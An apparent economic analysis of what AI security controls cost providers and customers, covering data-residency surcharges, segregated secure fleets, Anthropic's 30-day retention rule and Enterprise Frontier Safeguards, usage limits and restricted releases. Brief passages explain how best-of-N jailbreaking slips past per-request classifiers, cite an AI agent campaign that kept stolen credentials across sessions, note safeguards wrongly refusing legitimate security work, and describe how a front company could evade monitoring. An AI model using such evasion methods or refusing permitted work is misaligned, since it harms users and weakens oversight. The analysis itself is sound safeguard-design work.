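| Tokens sold per quarter | 500 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Added cost per million tokens that grows with sales | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Fixed cost spread over each million tokens | 1 cent | $1.00 |
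| Total | 4 cents | $1.03 |

If large sellers set the market price, the price will rise about 3 cents at first and perhaps 4 cents in the long run. The small seller will then be 99 cents short on every million tokens and may have to close. In the earlier four-company example, the loss of one seller raised the price by 97 cents, far more than the rule would cost a large company. Large developers can therefore profit from expensive rules. That is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

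The objection is weaker for rules about protecting frontier weights, because companies that train frontier models already have very large budgets. Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion in half a year on computing other than serving, and $5 million a quarter would be negligible beside that. The objection is much stronger for rules that also apply to a start-up that hosts someone else's open model for a few hospitals or banks.

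Exempting small companies helps them but weakens the case for a common rule, because exempt sellers can undercut those that must comply. California's SB 53, for example, requires only large frontier developers to publish a security framework. The exemption matters little while small sellers offer clearly weaker models, but it would matter more if one of them offered a model nearly as good.

Reducing the fixed cost would avoid some of this conflict. Brundage suggests that companies share security designs and that governments pay for some of the research, which would help small sellers most. If a shared, tested design cut the fixed cost in the example from $5 million to $500,000, the small seller's burden would fall from $1.03 to $0.13 per million tokens, while the large seller's would fall by less than a cent.

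## Selling extra security and imposing costs other than price

A general price rise makes every customer pay for a control, including those who have no use for it. Providers can separately sell controls that matter only to certain customers, such as processing data in one country for a bank whose regulator wants this. Other controls have to cover everyone who uses a powerful model. Providers have imposed much of the burden of these controls in forms other than money, for example by keeping users' conversations or making customers wait for access.

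### What the surcharges pay for

| Extra | Published price | What the price seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests processed only in the United States | 10% on every kind of token | Cost or willingness to pay; outsiders can't tell which |
| Gemini on Google's hardware at the customer's own site | Private quote | Outsiders can't tell |
| Gemini for US government agencies (2025 offer) | Under 50 cents per agency per year | Neither; Google wanted market share |
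| Confidential inference on a frontier model | Developers don't appear to publish one | No price to judge |

Anthropic's *Data residency* lists US-only inference at 1.1 times the standard rate for Claude 4.6 and later models. For Fable 5.1, the surcharge adds $5 to the standard price of $50 per million output tokens.

US-only requests raise Anthropic's costs because it can't send them to idle machines abroad, so it needs more spare machines in the US. But those machines can still take requests from everywhere else when they have room. The surcharge is also large compared with the cost of serving. At a gross margin of 85%, Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, so an extra 10 cents would cover a two-thirds rise in that cost.

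Anthropic's 10% surcharge for US-only requests may not be mostly profit. When American chips are scarce, a US-only request may displace another sale, which costs Anthropic almost the full price. A company that prices at a fixed multiple of its costs would also charge 10% more if its costs rose by 10%. Still, the round number looks more like a convention than a measurement. In October 2025, Anthropic listed the same 10% premium for regional versions of Claude on both AWS and Google Cloud, even though they have different buildings and chips.

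Customers who don't need an immediate answer can more than offset the surcharge for US-only processing by using batch jobs, which Anthropic runs when it has room. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for worldwide processing, $5.50 and $27.50 for US-only processing, and $2.75 and $13.75 for US-only batch jobs.

Dedicated capacity costs more to provide when a customer can't keep it busy. In the earlier example, a customer who averaged ten requests at a time used 2.5 times as much machine time per token as they would have on a full shared group. But Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API pricing* refers customers to a sales representative for a quote. A seller who prices each deal separately can base the price on the cost of the idle machines, the customer's willingness to pay, or both.

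Google's government offer shows that stronger security doesn't always come at a higher price. Gemini for Government had approval at the High level of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, yet Constellation Research's *Google Cloud's Gemini for Government ups the LLM price war* gives a price of under 50 cents per agency per year. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered $1 plans. Those prices could not cover the cost of a security audit, and Constellation Research says the companies were competing for usage and market share. TechRadar's *Google has an all-new Gemini AI service* reports that the deal would last only until 2026, so it is weak evidence of what agencies will pay in the long run.

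The benchmarks for confidential inference can be used to estimate a surcharge based on cost. A 15% loss of throughput raises the cost of serving by 18%, and at Anthropic's average margin that increase is less than 3% of the price. A provider that charged 10% extra would probably be basing the surcharge mainly on what customers are willing to pay, unless low demand left many of the protected machines idle.

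### When a separate tier is cheaper

Suppose customers keep 1,000 of the earlier $24-an-hour machines busy on average. A tenth of the traffic comes from customers who want a security control that reduces throughput by 15%. The provider can install the control on every machine or only on a separate fleet.

Splitting the fleet strands capacity, because idle machines in one part can't help when the other part is full. If customers' requests rise and fall independently, many of the swings cancel out in a large fleet, and the spare capacity it needs grows only with the square root of its average load. Suppose an average load of *L* machines requires a total of

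*L* + 3√*L*

One shared fleet then needs 1,095 machines. Two fleets with average loads of 900 and 100 need 990 and 130, or 1,120 in total, so splitting the fleet takes 25 more machines even before anyone installs the control. The control adds about 18% to the size of any fleet that uses it.

| Throughput lost | Extra machines if everyone gets the control | Added cost per million tokens, all customers | Extra machines with a separate tier | Added cost per million tokens, tier customers only |
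|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 17 | 1 cent | 27 | 18 cents |
| 3% | 34 | 2 cents | 29 | 19 cents |
| 15% | 193 | 13 cents | 48 | 32 cents |

With a 15% loss, protecting everyone costs about $4,600 an hour and the tier costs about $1,150. If the customers who want the control value it at $1 per million tokens and nobody else values it, the protection is worth $3,600 an hour, so only the tier is worth providing.

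The general rollout needs fewer machines once the loss falls below about 2.5%. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1.5% and 3% for encrypting a large model, one below that threshold and one above it. A provider that sells confidential inference as an extra today might therefore save money by giving it to everyone once the software improves further.

Very small tiers are expensive. If only 1% of the traffic needs the control, splitting it off leaves nine machines idle to serve a load that needs ten. The idle machines alone add 60 cents per million tokens, almost as much as the tokens normally cost to produce. The problem is worse for a frontier model, which may need tens of chips to run even one copy.

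The tier could cost less than calculated here for two reasons. The provider could let ordinary customers use idle protected machines, though their requests would run slightly slower. Real customers also tend to be busy at the same hours, so sharing a fleet saves less spare capacity than it would under the square-root rule, and splitting the fleet therefore leaves less capacity unused.

Some controls don't work as an optional extra. A thief can take the weights from the least protected fleet, so the provider has to protect every fleet that holds them. Screening for dangerous use has the same problem, since an attacker would choose the unscreened tier.

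### Why Anthropic keeps Fable conversations

Mandatory data retention is the clearest case of a security measure that burdens customers without adding to their bill. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available.

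The rule took away zero data retention (ZDR), which many businesses already had. Under ZDR, a provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the change affects organisations with ZDR, while consumers are unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. An organisation that wants to use Fable and keep ZDR for its other work has to separate the two. On Microsoft's Foundry, for example, it needs a second Azure subscription with retention turned on.

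Anthropic wants the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to get one through. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 78%. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can't detect this pattern. The same applies to espionage or extortion campaigns spread over many sessions, and to thieves who use a business's stolen credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

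The policy followed months of internal work. On 29 March, Anthropic finished a report on how retention could improve its safeguards, and by early May it had begun a major project on retention for future models. The security reasoning is sound, although Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks the retained data has exposed or shown why 30 days is the right period.

### The conflict with customers who allow no retention

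Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion. By default, its staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag. Every access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

These limits don't remove the difficulty for regulated businesses. Anthropic reports that adding another company that holds sensitive data can oblige a business to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Rules may also restrict who can see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't among those permitted. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises another concern for buyers by suggesting that safety monitoring and government visibility have moved closer together.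 It notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on voluntarily sharing new models with the government. This link is weak because the order covers models, not customers' conversations.

Rivals made the rule harder to sustain. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* calls it a "big unforced error" because OpenAI and others had kept zero retention. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed away from the rule after businesses complained, on 1 September, twelve weeks after it took effect.

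There is little evidence on lost business. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problem in its October prospectus. Mowshowitz attributes slower growth in the third quarter to this problem, unpopular versions of Opus and a strong competing model from OpenAI, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus of a separate risk, that government actions could reduce revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

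A security measure that uses hardly any computing power can be one of the most expensive a provider adopts if it reduces sales. If retention had reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 1%, the company would have lost $170 million in sales and, at an 85% margin, about $145 million in gross profit. That lost profit is more than twice the earlier estimate of $63 million a quarter for a control that takes 5% of throughput.

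### Moving the data to the customer

Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse. If they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff then examine the conversations and, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), report back to Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's employees can read the conversations.

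A public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November. Pogorelec reports that it covers Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft to follow. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps all the data in its own environment.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data, which should cost little compared with what they pay for tokens. A business that exchanges a trillion tokens a month produces about 4 terabytes of text. Storing it for a month would cost $80 at a hypothetical two cents per gigabyte, and moving all of it once would cost $200 at five cents per gigabyte. The same business would pay Anthropic $5 million for the tokens, at an average of $5 per million.

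Staff time matters more. If the system creates 20 cases a week and each takes half an hour to review, someone spends ten hours a week on work that Anthropic's reviewers might otherwise have done. A large bank already has a team for this, but a start-up may have to hire someone.

EFS is well suited to cases of stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to find the thief. It offers less protection when the customer is the attacker. A front company could ignore its own alerts or report finding nothing, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check the conversations. That may be one reason Anthropic limits EFS to organisations it has approved. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that completing the application form doesn't guarantee access.

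Eligible customers didn't have to wait for the beta. From September, Anthropic let them use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications, as a temporary measure it can withdraw. Its real-time classifiers still check their traffic, but for almost three months Anthropic served these trusted customers without the monitoring it had called necessary. Customers who didn't qualify remained under the 30-day rule.

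### Usage limits and identity checks

A usage limit caps how much one account can use a model. It restricts what a thief can do with a stolen password and slows distillation. If each account can generate 10 million tokens a day and a rival needs 10 billion to train an imitation, one account would take almost three years, but a hundred accounts would take ten days. The limit slows the rival only if the provider can tell that the hundred accounts belong to the same person.

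Most limits also ration scarce machines, and customers can often pay for higher limits. Google sells two versions of its top consumer subscription in the United States, at $99.99 and $199.99 a month (Franzen 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*), and the more expensive one has higher limits. Charging for higher limits makes sense for managing demand, but a well-funded attacker can buy them too.

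Identity checks make limits harder to evade and let providers loosen other controls for people with a good reason. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a Cyber Verification Program that gives organisations a way to avoid wrongful refusals when their legitimate security work may trigger the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7. The paperwork takes about as long for a consultant who spends $500 a year on Claude as for a company that spends $5 million, so it is a much heavier burden on the consultant.

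### Releasing a model to some customers first

Google's two autumn releases allow a comparison between open and restricted access. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*). On 28 October it announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon but gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It extended Carbon to the same broad groups that had Argon 13 days later, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Franzen reports that a cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails remains restricted.

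The early users got access through the Fairwind Program, which Google launched on 2 September for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that models that can find and fix software flaws can also help attackers, so defenders should get them first.

Google launched both models, including the restricted one, at the same introductory rate of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a launch listing based on Google's announcement. TrustList's *Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers at $2 and $10* adds that Carbon's price was due to double after 30 November and that Carbon uses more tokens than Argon. A task may therefore cost more on Carbon even at the same price per token.

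Anthropic also restricts Mythos 5.2 to approved partners without charging a premium for it. Its price page lists cached input at 20 cents per million tokens for both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and says this is 0.025 times the normal input price. The normal price must therefore be $8 per million tokens for both.

### Limiting access or charging more

A higher price would keep out legitimate users rather than attackers. Suppose an attack needs 50 million output tokens and is expected to bring in $100,000. At $50 per million tokens, the model costs the attacker $2,500. Raising the price tenfold increases that to $25,000, and the attack would still be profitable. A hospital with $5,000 to spend on checking its own software could afford the same number of tokens at the original price but not at the higher one. An attacker with a stolen account pays nothing at either price. With vetting, the provider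 at least asks who the customer is and what the model is for, and can revoke access later.

A head start is also valuable only if defenders get it before attackers do, and setting a price can't ensure that. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws each week, about 28% are left after 13 days. Many of the fixes will be in software that everyone uses, so they also protect companies outside the programme. The benefit depends on how much better the restricted model is. In July, Google limited access to an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and reported that it had found 55 confirmed flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, compared with 47 for the ordinary version of Flash (Quartz). That gives defenders a useful but modest advantage.

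The main objection is that restricted access favours large, well-known customers. Google DeepMind names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies as its priorities. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Starting with these organisations is reasonable because their data and systems matter to millions of people, but they are also the customers with the most money and the best connections to an AI company's sales staff.

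This result can arise without favouritism. If vetting an applicant costs a provider $2,000 and its margin is 85%, it recovers the cost in less than a day from a customer who spends $1 million a year, but needs more than two years to recover it from one who spends $1,000 a year. A volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies rely on may therefore be an excellent candidate for early access but a poor commercial prospect. Providers could reduce the bias by publishing their criteria and covering the cost of places reserved for such people.

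The objection matters more the longer the restriction lasts. A small company outside Fairwind waited 13 days for Carbon, and a delay that short would rarely change its prospects. Anthropic has limited Mythos to approved partners since June and lists no date for a wider release. Everyone else can buy the same underlying model, sold as Fable with additional safeguards, but those safeguards may block the work on which a small security company competes with an approved partner.
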